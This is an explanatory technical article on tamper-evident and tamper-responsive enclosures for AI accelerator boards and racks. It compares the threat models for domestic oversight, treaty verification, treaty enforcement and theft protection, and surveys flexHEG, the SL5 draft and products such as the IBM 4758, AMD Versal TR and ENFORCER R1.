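# Tamper-responsive enclosures for high-power AI accelerator boards and racks

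## What these enclosures are and why AI hardware might need them

A tamper-responsive enclosure is a closed housing that detects attempts to break into it and responds immediately and automatically. It usually erases the secret keys stored inside, and harsher designs also ruin the electronics. Banks and governments have used such housings for decades to protect small cryptographic devices. In 2025, researchers proposed building them around the processors that train and run AI models, so that companies or rival states could make credible promises about how they use their computing power. This would extend the technique from devices the size of an expansion card to cabinets that draw more than 200 kilowatts.

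### A module that erases its keys

The IBM 4758 was the leading commercial cryptographic processor of the early 2000s. It is a hardware security module (HSM), a small computer that stores and uses cryptographic keys inside a protected housing, and banks used it to handle customers' PINs. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Tamper Resistance* describes its layers. A solid aluminium shield encloses the processor and memory and contains the radio signals that the circuits emit. The shield is wrapped in a security mesh, a dense pattern of conducting tracks that a circuit monitors for cuts, shorts and other changes. The 4758's mesh is a urethane sheet with four overlapping zigzag patterns. The layer over the mesh is potting, a hard resin that fills the space around the electronics and is difficult to remove without damage. IBM chose a resin chemically similar to the sheet, so that someone cutting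 inwards has trouble finding the tracks.

If a thief drills into the enclosure, the bit will very probably cut a track as it goes through the resin. The monitoring circuit detects the break, and the module wipes the memory that holds its keys, so the thief gets the chips without the keys. Engineers call this wiping zeroization.

The same terms apply to larger enclosures. The boundary is the closed surface that the enclosure monitors, and an opening is any place where power, data, air or coolant passes through it. A trip occurs when the sensing circuit registers an attack, rightly or wrongly, and starts the response. A trip without an attack is a false alarm, which cold can cause. The better modules treat low temperature as a sign of attack because chilled memory keeps its contents for a while after losing power. Aircraft holds can get as cold as −40°C, so modules can trip during shipping,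 and Anderson's group bought some on eBay that were dead on arrival.

The 4758 was the first commercial product to reach the top level of FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic devices. That level, the fourth, demands the strongest physical protection. The steps between levels are uneven, and experts often found level 3 devices easy to attack, according to *Tamper Resistance*. Anderson and students at Cambridge tried to break the 4758 from 2000 to 2005 and never found a way through the hardware. However, the banking software that most customers ran on it had a flawed interface, and they found that a programmer could extract PINs and keys by sending a series of permitted commands, which a mesh can't prevent.

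### What there would be to enclose

An accelerator is a chip built for AI computation, such as a data centre GPU, with its attached memory. Nvidia's current one is the Rubin GPU, which Nvidia lists with 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory. Two Rubin GPUs and one Vera CPU, an ordinary processor that manages them, form a unit that Nvidia calls a superchip. Two superchips go into a tray, a removable server unit, and 18 trays go into a rack, the cabinet that holds and connects them. The full rack, called the Vera Rubin NVL72, has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. The server maker Supermicro announced its first shipments of these racks in September 2026, according to ServerNews' *Supermicro начала поставки NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 с CDU на 1,8 МВт* (2026). Nvidia says CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius are already running them.

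The compute trays share the cabinet with other equipment. For the previous generation, the GB300 NVL72, Lenovo Press lists 18 compute trays, nine switch trays and six or eight power shelves, all joined by a backplane of cable cartridges at the rear. The Vera Rubin rack belongs to the same family of designs. The switch trays handle heavy traffic between GPUs. NVIDIA gives 3 terabytes per second for each GPU's links inside the rack, compared with 0.45 for its share of the external network connections. Power arrives as low-voltage direct current. For example, the eight-GPU Rubin server on GIGABYTE's product page *G2L4-SD4-LA08* draws power from a 54-volt busbar (a solid metal conductor). Its liquid cooling includes leak detection.

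Liquid coolant carries heat away from the chips through cold plates, which are metal plates with liquid channels, pressed against each hot chip. The coolant can enter the rack at 45°C, which is warm by the standards of older data centres. After leaving the cold plates, it flows to a coolant distribution unit, a heat exchanger that transfers the heat to a separate loop serving the building.

The amounts of heat are large and rising. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* puts a single Rubin GPU at 2.3 kilowatts, up from 1.8 in the earlier specification. That figure comes from a press report, not an Nvidia data sheet, but if it is right, the four GPUs in a tray about 4.5 centimetres high together give off 9.2 kilowatts. For the whole rack, Nvidia uses a thermal design power of 227 kilowatts at the highest GPU setting. Engineers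 use this figure to size the power and cooling, and actual draw varies with the work. The GB300 rack needed 135 kilowatts, with peaks of up to 155. Racks filled with eight-GPU servers can reach 305 kilowatts in GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA HGX Rubin NVL8* configuration.

Other companies also build at this scale. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) lists Amazon's Trainium 3, AMD's Helios racks and Google's TPUs as competition, so an enclosure designed for one Nvidia cabinet would leave some of this hardware unprotected.

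### The proposal to bring the two together

The plan is called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) sets it out for ARIA, a British government research funder, and builds on a concept from David Dalrymple, one of the paper's four authors. The plan is meant for states that fear each other's AI programmes. They might accept limits on their own programmes if they could check that the others were complying, but ordinary inspection would expose military and commercial secrets, and it is hard to find a third party that every major power would trust. Under flexHEG, the hardware would do the checking in that third party's place.

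One proposal would place each accelerator in a secure enclosure with a guarantee processor, an auditable chip that monitors the accelerator's use and checks it against agreed rules. Several accelerators could also share one enclosure and one guarantee processor. The guarantee processor would sit between the accelerator and the outside world, with access to the data and instructions going in and out. Its design would be open source so that suspicious parties could examine it for back doors.

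For example, one party might pledge to keep the total computation used to train any one model below a limit. Each guarantee processor counts the arithmetic operations on its own accelerator. The processors exchange authenticated messages, add up the counts across every machine in the training run, and sign a statement that the total stayed under the limit. The other party checks the signature and learns that the pledge held, without seeing the exact total or anything about the model. Similar statements could cover a chip's approximate location or a model's score on an automated safety test.

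Enforcement is optional. With a ruleset installed, the guarantee processor could block forbidden workloads. It could also stop the accelerator from running if the owner misses a regular firmware update, which might be due every three months, for example. The proposal doesn't settle who would control the rules, which might be the owner alone or a quorum of states.

All of this fails if the owner can tamper with the hardware. The owner could rewire the board so that data bypasses the guarantee processor and then run anything unobserved, or extract the signing key and sign any statement without that processor. The enclosure is meant to prevent both attacks. When it detects tampering, it wipes the secrets on both chips, including the signing key. Petrie and colleagues add an optional second response, disablement, which makes the accelerator permanently unable to compute, for example by blowing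 many microscopic fuses on the chip. They keep the tamper circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. Otherwise, a state buying the hardware would have to worry that a rival could disable its data centres by sending a message.

A tamper-evident enclosure, which is built so that a break-in leaves signs an inspector can find later, is sometimes enough. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the engineering companion to the proposal, Petrie and Aarne (2025) consider it sufficient for verification, as long as nobody could tamper with a large number of devices undetected. A promise about future use is harder to secure, because an owner might break it openly, and a broken seal does not stop a computation. For such promises, they want a tamper-responsive enclosure that disables the accelerator before an attacker can get past the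 guarantee processor or take its keys.

As a rough guess, the companion report also puts the acceptable extra cost of the whole system at 1–2 percent in typical scenarios, 5 percent where regulation requires the system, and 20 percent where there is high-level support for it. The goal is to have a version ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the big data centre construction projects of this decade. That date rules out the cleanest approach, which is to design the hardware into the accelerator from the start. Such hardware would need an estimated 3.7 to 7.9 years, counting from when the manufacturer begins work, to displace older chips in frontier AI development. The report therefore looks closely at parts that could be retrofitted, and a retrofitted enclosure has to fit around trays and racks not designed for one.

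The overview calls for devices that withstand even state-level adversaries. It expresses confidence that some variant of the proposal is feasible, though early versions may have to compromise on security. But Petrie and Aarne judge that nation-state attackers can probably compromise the best enclosures that exist today. They cannot estimate the cost per device of such an attack, which matters a great deal when the cheating would involve thousands of accelerators.

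### Why encryption and attestation on the chip do not suffice

Recent accelerators already include protection called confidential computing. The hardware encrypts data while programs are using it and provides attestation, a statement signed with the device's secret key about what the device is and what it is running. A customer who rents a machine in someone else's data centre can check the attestation before sending anything valuable. Coverage has improved quickly since April 2025, when Nvidia's early version worked only within a single server. According to VentureBeat, the Vera Rubin NVL72 is the first platform to cover a whole rack, encrypting every bus across its 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the links between the GPUs.

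Confidential computing needs no mesh, resin or changes to the cooling, but its makers mostly do not promise protection against someone who has the machine on a workbench. In an October 2025 security bulletin, AMD put physical attacks outside the scope of its confidential computing technology and said it planned no mitigation for a newly reported one. SC Media reported that Intel took the same position. When Petrie and Aarne examined Nvidia's implementation, Nvidia did not claim that it was secure against sophisticated physical tampering. AMD was responding to work by researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, who showed in 2025 that physical access was enough to defeat the protections of current Intel and AMD server processors and to undermine the attestation of Nvidia GPUs.

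The exclusion is defensible for the makers' usual customers. A cloud tenant mostly fears malicious software and snooping administrators, and the data centre's walls, guards and alarms keep strangers away from the hardware. Under an arms-control style agreement, however, the suspect owns the building, employs the guards, and has years of undisturbed access to thousands of identical machines to practise on.

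Attestation has a second gap that better hardware security would not close. It can show that a machine ran approved software, but it does not stop the owner from also running other software on the same machine without reporting it. Firmware that needs a periodic licence to keep working would be closer to enforcement. Petrie and Aarne consider this option, but they note that firmware protections are not fully resistant to physical attack either.

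On-chip protection can still be useful for governance. Petrie and Aarne think its limited security may be enough within one country, where a company would find it difficult to hide a major effort to attack the hardware. Between states, they see it as a stopgap until more trusted hardware exists, and would prefer to back it with tamper-evident seals, extra sensors and intelligence agencies watching for cheating.

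### Heat, size and repair

HSM makers can build a module that a university group fails to open in five years, but heat is the first obstacle to building a bigger one for AI chips. The 4758 sits in solid resin, and a 2.3-kilowatt chip could not be expected to survive encased that way. The reported figure for Rubin is nearly double the 1,200 watts per chip that Petrie and Aarne took as the upper end in April 2025. The boundary must either run between the chip and its cold plate, where it has to be very thin and conduct heat very well, or enclose the cold plate too. If it encloses the cold plate, the heat has to get out some other way, most simply through openings for coolant pipes, which an HSM does not need.

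A mesh around a tray or a rack has far more surface than one around a card, and so more room for a flaw. An attacker who defeats it once also gets every accelerator inside, which means four in a tray or 72 in a rack. Enclosing a single accelerator avoids these problems, but then the 3 terabytes per second that each GPU exchanges with its neighbours must cross the boundary, preferably encrypted.

Repair is another difficulty. NVIDIA counts 1,296 of its own chips and memory stacks in one Vera Rubin rack, excluding pipes, connectors and power supplies, and the more parts an enclosure holds, the likelier it is that one will need attention. For security, Petrie and Aarne would prefer never to open an enclosure once it is closed. HSM makers came close to this by about 2000, when the better products kept batteries and other serviceable parts outside the core and potted the rest. An AI rack is harder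 to divide this way because the accelerators themselves can fail. Each time a technician opens the boundary, someone must then give the device new keys and a new trusted identity (re-provisioning) and make sure that nothing else changed in the meantime. *Tamper Resistance* recounts that the difficult opponent for banks' early modules was the maintenance engineer, who could disable the sensors on one visit and take the keys on the next. In an AI data centre, that engineer would work for the party whose promises the enclosure is supposed to secure.

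## Deciding whether the enclosure must react or only show tampering

Anyone specifying an enclosure must first decide whether it has to act during a break-in or only let an inspector see the damage afterwards. A tamper-evident design is much easier. Petrie and Aarne think it would probably need neither a battery nor a self-destruct mechanism, and they estimate that adapting existing seals, locks and cameras to data centre accelerators would take 2 to 10 person-years. A tamper-responsive design needs sensors that never lose power and a circuit that can destroy something valuable, possibly by mistake.

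The choice depends on who is likely to attack and whether that attacker minds being caught. A covert adversary cheats only when it expects to go unnoticed, while an overt adversary attacks openly and accepts the consequences. In an appendix on threat models, Petrie and Aarne apply this distinction to four uses of the hardware.

### Four uses and their attackers

The mildest case is domestic oversight, where a national regulator checks AI companies. A company that wants to cheat usually has the machines in its own building, but it must also hide the cheating from its staff, since any employee might report it. Petrie and Aarne therefore expect only a few trusted people to take part. These people might buy knowledge of a firmware flaw that would look accidental if found, or alter a few machines and report them lost. Such schemes can still grow large, as when dozens of Volkswagen employees worked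 on the modifications that let its cars cheat on emissions tests. A tamper-evident enclosure is enough here if the regulator inspects at random and treats a missing accelerator like an opened one.

When the hardware verifies a treaty, the potential attacker is a state. It is still a covert adversary, since a state that broke the treaty openly would leave nothing to verify. But it can assign hundreds of specialists to the attack, and it may have helped to design or manufacture the enclosure. It could steer the design towards a housing that it knows to be weak against one type of laser attack. An enclosure that only shows tampering is still sufficient in principle, but a state laboratory must not be able to erase or forge the evidence.

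Under treaty enforcement, the state might also tamper openly. It could have thousands of experts look for a flaw, then develop a routine procedure for exploiting it across the whole fleet. A broken seal would reveal only what the state no longer hides, so this use calls for an enclosure that disables the hardware. The fear of sabotage by a rival is also greatest here, and Petrie and Aarne compare the subtler kind to Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges.

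In the last use, protection against theft, the owner wants the enclosure to work. The attacker is an outsider or a rogue employee trying to steal the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI system. Opening one machine may be enough. A thief who has already copied the weights may not care that the housing shows damage, and the owner cannot make them secret again. The enclosure must therefore erase keys and data while the attack is under way. It does not have to ruin the accelerator, but the owner has to learn of the attack, or a compromised machine could be put back into service. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator send a frequent "all OK" signal, so that staff can investigate any that stop sending it.

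### When evidence is enough

Tamper evidence can support claims about past use. Suppose an owner presents a signed statement that a training run stayed under an agreed limit. If an inspector later finds the enclosure intact, the statement stands. If the enclosure is broken, the inspector can disregard everything the device has signed since the last inspection that found it intact. The owner gains nothing by breaking the enclosure openly, because the statement is useful only if it is believed.

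The argument depends on inspectors looking at enough enclosures. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the arithmetic. If a share *p* of the devices is compromised and an inspector checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With 1 percent of devices compromised, 300 checks give a 95 percent chance of finding one. With 0.1 percent compromised, the same confidence takes about 3,000 checks. Because these numbers hardly depend on the size of the fleet, inspectors can check a smaller share of it when it is divided into many small enclosures than when it is divided into a few large ones. A million accelerators in racks of 72 would make about 13,900 enclosures. If 0.1 percent of them were compromised, that would be 14 racks holding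 about 1,000 accelerators, and inspectors would have to examine roughly a fifth of all the racks to be 95 percent sure of finding one.

The formula also assumes that checking a compromised device always reveals the tampering. If inspectors recognise only half of the opened seals, 300 checks have a 78 percent chance of catching an owner who has tampered with 1 percent of the devices, and it takes about 600 checks to bring that chance back to 95 percent. If the owner has found a way to reseal the enclosure perfectly, no number of checks will help. Petrie and Aarne say that some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, although they doubt that anyone could do this across a large part of a data centre without being noticed.

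Someone then has to decide whether a broken seal means tampering, since a clumsy technician can break one too. Cankaya describes this dilemma for verification faults in general. Deterrence weakens if the owner can pass off every anomaly as a malfunction, but the agreement soon collapses if the other side treats every malfunction as a violation. The parties need to agree beforehand on disclosure and investigation steps that end in a finding of either error or malice.

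A physically unclonable function (PUF) in the enclosure wall falls between reacting to tampering and only showing it. The device derives its secret key by measuring random manufacturing differences in the wall, and an intruder who damages the wall changes the measurements. The device can then no longer sign statements, so a verifier can detect the tampering from the missing signature, without anyone examining a seal. But the accelerator may still compute, so a PUF is better suited to supporting claims about the past than to enforcing promises.

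*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) proposes evidence of tampering as the general standard for governance hardware, following the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It argues that protection should make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and criminal groups, but that against states it only has to ensure that an attack leaves traces. States have laboratories that can edit a chip's circuits with an ion beam or probe them with microscopic needles, but Ansari considers it economically implausible to do this to thousands of chips one at a time.

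That argument is good when the attacker has to work on the chip itself, but weaker for retrofitted hardware. Petrie and Aarne favour the network card as the place for a guarantee processor that outsiders could add, and bypassing a card may be circuit-board work that technicians could learn and repeat. Ansari's standard also assumes that evidence will have consequences in time to matter, which may not hold in an open breach.

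### If the owner breaks every enclosure at once

A state might promise not to train any model above a certain size for the next five years, then expel the inspectors after two years and open every enclosure it owns. Evidence of tampering can protect the promise only if the other parties can notice the breach and stop it before the state has converted the hardware and finished the forbidden work.

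The owner could convert the same million accelerators, housed in 13,900 racks, in a matter of weeks. If a thousand crews each opened and rewired one rack a day, they would finish in two weeks. If every accelerator had its own enclosure and each crew converted ten a day, they would need 100 days. These rates are only illustrative. The real ones would depend on how often the modification succeeds, how much equipment is available, and the time and cost per device, as Petrie and Aarne point out for hardware attacks generally.

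The forbidden work might add little time to that. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of a large Llama 3 model, which took 54 days on 16,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs. That is 864,000 GPU-days, so a million of these older GPUs would finish in less than a day if the work divided perfectly. It would not, and a run worth breaking a treaty for would be much larger, but a big fleet still shortens training a great deal. If the owner promised not to use a model that already exists, they can start using it as soon as the first racks are free.

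More frequent inspection would not solve this. An owner who breaks out openly will probably turn the inspectors away at the gate, and the other parties will learn as much from that refusal as from a visit. They will still need a way to stop the machines. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, rely on shutdown as the last resort. If every chip sits in a monitored facility, the operator can cut the power to all of them from a single point. They expect this to be reliable even when other monitoring leaves doubt. In an open breach, however, the operator is the party breaking the agreement, so the switch helps only if someone else holds it and can keep the host state from taking it. Otherwise the other parties are left with sanctions or force, which a state willing to break out has presumably considered already.

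The main reason to want disablement is that nobody has to arrive in time. But it has to work against an owner who has rehearsed, since Cankaya notes that attackers can secretly test their methods on replicas. If the resulting method saves nine accelerators in ten, a state with a million of them keeps 900,000. Petrie and Aarne judge that nation-states can probably defeat the best existing enclosures, so a disabling enclosure built with today's methods would be more likely to delay such an owner and cause some losses than to make its promise binding.

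### Guards in place of stronger boxes

Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon, or ever, achieve full assurance against tampering by a highly capable adversary whose methods are unknown. The working paper therefore makes guards, access control and inspection a precondition for everything else. Cameras, sensors or vetted guards of diverse backgrounds would watch the equipment. The verifier would continuously monitor the outer perimeter, the people who enter, the devices they touch and the cabling of its own instruments. Inspectors would check any seals at random. Seals, PUFs and hardware signing keys can contribute, but none is ever the only layer of defence.

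Little of the system depends on a sealed accelerator. Network taps copy the traffic entering and leaving a group of machines and send the verifier only cryptographic fingerprints of it. The verifier can later pick some of these at random, and the owner must feed the matching data into an isolated set of computers that reruns the work and checks it against the rules. To cheat, the owner would have to get hidden work past the taps undetected or make them produce false records that pass the later checks. The design could use existing commercial parts and is meant to be deployable within weeks or months.

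The MIRI design assumes that the owner wants to stay hidden. A covert cheat has to defeat every layer on every attempt, because a single detection exposes the cheating, so several imperfect layers can add up to strong deterrence. An owner who no longer cares about detection can unplug the taps. The design is therefore a serious alternative to a tamper-responsive enclosure for verification, but it does not improve enforcement.

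Yonatan Cale's short post *Anti Tempering in a data center you control provides very different tradeoffs* tries to cover enforcement as well. It proposes putting the GPUs in something like a military base, or in a shared data centre that many parties monitor. Someone could still storm the site, take the GPUs and defeat the enclosures, but Cale assumes that it would take months to put them to use, and by then a war could have started. The enclosure becomes one layer among several and is useful even if it only slows the attacker down. Its designers do not have to find every bug in advance, and technicians can service it.

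Cale acknowledges that this relies on someone noticing the breach, that cameras can be hacked, and that the parties must be willing to respond seriously. The estimate of months is an assumption with no calculation behind it, and it seems to fit stolen GPUs better than a seized building. A thief has to find new power, cooling and networking for the GPUs, but a host state that takes over a shared data centre on its own soil gets all of these in working order, so only the enclosures can keep it from using the GPUs. The idea is strongest when the site is in a third country or on the territory of the party that fears cheating, because guards there can delay an attacker and the response does not depend on the suspect's cooperation.

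Parts fail in data centres, so an enclosure that technicians can open under guards' supervision is much easier to maintain. If several parties can actually secure the site together, a tamper-evident enclosure that takes a long time to break into is probably a better choice than one that destroys its contents.

### Hardware that nobody can guard

Petrie and Aarne recommend tamper-evident enclosures for hardware that inspectors can reach and whose misuse need not be prevented immediately. If either condition fails, seals and cameras are of little use, and the enclosure must react by itself. Some accelerators will be out of reach, because a state may refuse foreign guards entry to a military site and chips can disappear during shipment.

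Small sites are also hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts but might miss smaller ones. Nvidia gives the power of a Vera Rubin rack as 227 kilowatts, so 10 megawatts would supply about 44 racks, or nearly 3,200 GPUs, before allowing for cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten also report that hundreds of thousands to millions of AI chips worldwide have no known owner. An enclosure can't help with chips that never had one, but it may be the only protection left for a chip that left the factory in one and then went missing.

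The promise now depends entirely on the enclosure, which an opponent has unlimited time to attack. This may be acceptable against smugglers or a company, but Petrie and Aarne do not believe present enclosures can hold up against a state. Koopmanschap and Barten avoid the problem by requiring that all AI chips above a threshold sit in monitored facilities, and that owners switch off hardware whose use nobody can verify. That seems the sounder rule for high-stakes promises until better enclosures exist. Disablement would then be a precaution in case chips go missing, and would not justify leaving them unmonitored.

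### What the SL5 Standard asks for

The most detailed requirements for AI hardware so far concern theft and appear in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a task force that includes security staff from the leading AI labs. Security Level 5, or SL5, is the research organisation RAND's term for protection that could plausibly stop the most capable states. The draft turns this into controls that a company can adopt against an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

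Accelerators that handle the most sensitive models must have tamper protection wherever confidential data is unencrypted. That includes the compute cores and the accelerator's memory, since a chip has to decrypt data to calculate with it. The protected boundary must therefore enclose these large, hot parts as well as the small security circuit that holds the keys, which goes further than putting an HSM-style module inside an otherwise open server.

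The draft is much less definite about whether the enclosure must react. Thiergart and colleagues leave the mechanisms to each organisation's threat model and risk assessment. They say that detection mechanisms should identify tampering and that the response "may include" zeroization, but they set no reaction time and do not ask for the hardware to be disabled. A buyer who orders only an "SL5 enclosure" therefore cannot know how it will respond to tampering. For AI accelerators, leaving out erasure looks hard to justify unless guards are certain to reach the attacker before the theft succeeds, because even one theft cannot be undone.

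The same draft requires two authorised people to be present at all times in the protected areas. It also requires guards to respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if sensitive material is in the open, or within 15 if it is locked in approved containers. An enclosure inside such a room has to hold out only for the minutes before guards arrive, or finish erasing in that time. At a site that an adversary owns, an attack has no such time limit.

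Thiergart and colleagues want buyers to write tamper protection into purchase contracts while the chip is still being designed. They also want chip makers to guard against tampering during design and manufacture, since a back door from the factory would bypass any protection added later. Organisations would inspect critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests. Their draft lists the availability of suitable accelerators in time as an open question.

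### How much burden the choice may add

Owners will accept only limited expense and disruption. Petrie and Aarne give rough limits of 1–2, 5 or 20 percent, depending on regulation and high-level support, which must cover both the guarantee processor and the enclosure. For a $1 billion data centre, the lowest limit allows $10–20 million in total and the highest $200 million. Cankaya expects acceptance to depend on keeping the cost below 10 percent, and ideally below 1 percent. Adding two spare accelerators to a sealed rack of 72 increases the number of accelerators by 2.8 percent, which can use up the smaller budgets on its own.

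Petrie and Aarne also set goals for daily operation. The enclosure should ideally work with both air and liquid cooling, and should not make it significantly harder for heat to leave the chip. False alarms should be rare. Accelerators should stay about as reliable as before, either because technicians can still maintain them or because the system can keep running with some parts broken. Petrie and Aarne give no numbers for these goals, so whoever writes the specification has to supply them.

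The harsher the response, the lower the acceptable false-alarm rate should be. In a tamper-evident system, a false alarm requires an inspection. If a false alarm makes the enclosure erase keys, someone has to re-provision the device, and if it disables the accelerator, the owner loses the chip. It therefore makes sense to choose the mildest response that the application allows.

| Use | Likely attacker | Does the attacker mind being caught? | Minimum response |
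|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic oversight | AI company | Yes | Lasting evidence, with random inspections |
| Treaty verification | State | Yes | Evidence that a state laboratory cannot erase or forge |
| Treaty enforcement | State | Not necessarily | Disablement, unless other parties hold the site and can cut the power |
| Protection from theft | Outside thief or rogue employee | Often not, once the data is out | Immediate erasure of keys and data, and an alarm |

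## Choosing what to enclose, from a single chip to a whole rack

After deciding how an enclosure must respond to tampering, its designers have to decide how much hardware to put inside it. It could surround a single chip package (the accelerator's silicon and memory on their shared base), the board that carries the package, a tray, a rack or a whole room. A larger enclosure keeps more of the traffic between accelerators inside and requires less help from the chip maker, but each successful break-in exposes more accelerators.

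### Five places for the boundary

The table compares the options for hardware like the Vera Rubin NVL72. The areas are rough figures for plain boxes measuring 10 × 10 × 1 cm around a package, 20 × 15 × 5 cm around a board with one accelerator, 80 × 44 × 4.5 cm around a tray, and 2.2 × 1.1 × 0.6 m around a rack. The room is 20 × 10 m and 4 m high, and holds 40 racks.

| Boundary | Monitored area | Openings | Links to encrypt | Accelerators exposed per breach | Retrofit? | Whose cooperation |
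|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip package | 0.02 m² | Contacts for data and for power at about 1 volt | All links off the package | 1 | No | Chip maker |
| Accelerator board | 0.1 m² | 54-volt power, data, and coolant if the cold plate is inside | All links off the board | 1, or 2 on a Rubin superchip | Sometimes | Board maker, or a third party with access to the boards |
| Tray | 0.8 m² | 54-volt power, accelerator links, network, coolant | Accelerator links and network | 4 | Yes | Server maker and operator |
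| Rack | 9 m² | Mains power, network, coolant | Network between racks | 72 | Yes | Rack maker and operator |
| Room | 640 m² | Building power, outside network, coolant, doors | Links that leave the room | 2,880 | Yes | Operator and whoever guards the site |

A package boundary is the hardest to add and probably the hardest to attack. Petrie and Aarne expect that tampering with the logic on a chip would take advanced equipment such as a focused ion beam machine. The protection can also go on early in the supply chain, so nobody has to guard a bare accelerator on its way to the data centre. But the chip maker has to design it in, and getting power through it is difficult. Chip logic runs at roughly one volt, so a 2.3-kilowatt accelerator takes in more than 2,000 amps. That current is spread over a large share of the contacts on the underside of the package, so a mesh can't simply cover that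 side.

An accelerator board usually carries the voltage regulators too, so a boundary around it can admit 54-volt power at only about 43 amps. Enclosing the regulators also makes voltage glitch attacks harder, because regulators smooth out brief disturbances from outside. In such an attack, someone briefly disturbs the power supply while a chip is checking its firmware's signature, and the chip may then accept firmware it should reject. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates chips that tampering would destroy as moderately feasible, within one to five years. Some versions would need new chips, while others might work on existing ones after temporary physical access.

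Trays suit a retrofit better, because an enclosure built to a standard tray format does not have to fit one particular chip as closely. The tray also holds the network cards, which are the most likely place for a retrofitted guarantee processor. If the boundary enclosed only the accelerator, an attacker could feed the guarantee processor false data over the connection between the accelerator and the network card. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes protecting a whole server in this way, with tamper protection in the server's housing and separate monitoring devices to detect forbidden use.

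Designing a rack enclosure requires even less knowledge of what is inside. The enclosure can contain the power shelves that convert mains electricity to 54-volt direct current. The rack's 227 kilowatts can then enter at about 320 amps per phase from a 415-volt three-phase supply, instead of 4,200 amps at 54 volts. Petrie and Aarne mention an entire data centre as the extreme case. At that size, the boundary consists of walls, cameras and guarded doors, and technicians work inside it.

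### AMD's sensing die on the back of a chip

The first reference point for these comparisons is AMD's Versal TR (for "tamper-resistant") devices, which are not yet on sale. AMD announced them on 12 November 2026 in a press release reproduced in TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*. They combine ordinary processors, AI circuits and programmable logic, which customers can configure as their own circuits.

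The transistors on a chip sit beneath layers of metal wiring, which obstruct attacks from the front. But silicon lets infrared light through, so a laser aimed at the bare back can read or disturb the transistors. AMD bonds a second die over the whole back of the main one, with sensors that detect physical attacks. The device will not boot if someone has tampered with the protective die or removed it. AMD has also added a detector for voltage glitches, including those that hit two supply lines at once.

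AMD expects to ship samples in the second half of 2027 and to start production in the first half of 2028. Customers can begin designing now with standard chips that have the same footprint.

These devices are much slower than a kilowatt-class accelerator. The fastest performs up to 369 trillion 8-bit operations per second, less than a fifth of the 1,980 trillion that Petrie and Aarne use for Nvidia's older H100. VentureBeat lists the Rubin GPU at 50,000 trillion operations per second in a coarser 4-bit format. Even if Rubin did 8-bit work at only a quarter of that speed, it would be more than 30 times faster than the best Versal TR. AMD's announcement gives no power figure. An accelerator's cold plate also normally sits on the back of the chip, where the protective die would go, so most of the heat in a Rubin-class part would have to pass through that die.

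Timing is another obstacle, because Petrie and Aarne estimate that protected accelerators would displace the rest 3.7 to 7.9 years after work on them begins. If accelerator makers began work on a similar die when Versal TR enters production in 2028, that would happen between about 2032 and 2036.

A Versal TR device might be useful much sooner as a guarantee processor. Sugue (2026), in *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security*, lists data centre networking among the device's target markets. Programmable logic has an advantage in this role because outsiders can audit its configuration. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) adds that someone who sabotages the chip at the factory cannot know what circuit it will later contain.

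The Versal TR may also be fast enough. Petrie and Aarne want a guarantee processor to be able to recheck the work of one of the 192 cores in a Blackwell chip, the generation before Rubin. By VentureBeat's figures, one core's share of the chip's throughput is about 104 trillion 4-bit operations per second, which the fastest Versal TR nominally exceeds. It would also have to keep up with the network card's traffic, which Petrie and Aarne want encrypted at 800 gigabits per second or more.

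### Private Machines' wrapped server board

The ENFORCER R1, made by Private Machines, puts an x86 computer, the type found in most PCs and servers, inside a tamper-responsive enclosure. According to its public *FIPS 140-2 Security Policy*, an outer metal box contains an inner one, and a tamper-sensitive membrane completely covers the inner box. A secure microcontroller stores keys, monitors the membrane and erases the keys if it detects tampering.

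The module needs only small openings, because all its interfaces are pins on two ribbon cables. These carry power, two serial lines, signals for status lights and a control line for erasing the keys by hand. Power lines can leak secrets, because a chip's power consumption varies with the data it processes. Private Machines therefore filters the supply, and estimates that the signal an outsider could observe is 100 decibels (a factor of ten billion) to 350 decibels below the computer's true power draw. A rack would need the same kind of filtering on a supply of 227 kilowatts.

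The policy's chapters on hardware and physical security give no dimensions, wattage or cooling method. The size and power can be guessed from the list of compatible Supermicro motherboards, which are about 17 cm square and have processors that draw roughly 100 watts or less. A single Rubin GPU, at the reported 2.3 kilowatts, gives off more than 20 times as much heat.

*Certificate #3932* (2021), from the US standards agency NIST, validates the module at FIPS 140-2 Level 4, but it excludes the x86 computer from the requirements and requires it to stay switched off. If someone turns the computer on, the microcontroller erases most of its keys and permanently records that the certificate is invalid, and a status light turns blue. In the certified configuration, the enclosure's main source of heat is therefore off. *Private Machines*, a product page from software partner HashiCorp, advertises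 the ENFORCER SRX1 as a Level 4 certified "cloud-ready server". Buyers should ask whether that certification covers the running computer. The R1's certificate reached its sunset date in May 2026, according to sec-certs' *ENFORCER R1*, and a successor was awaiting review in September 2025.

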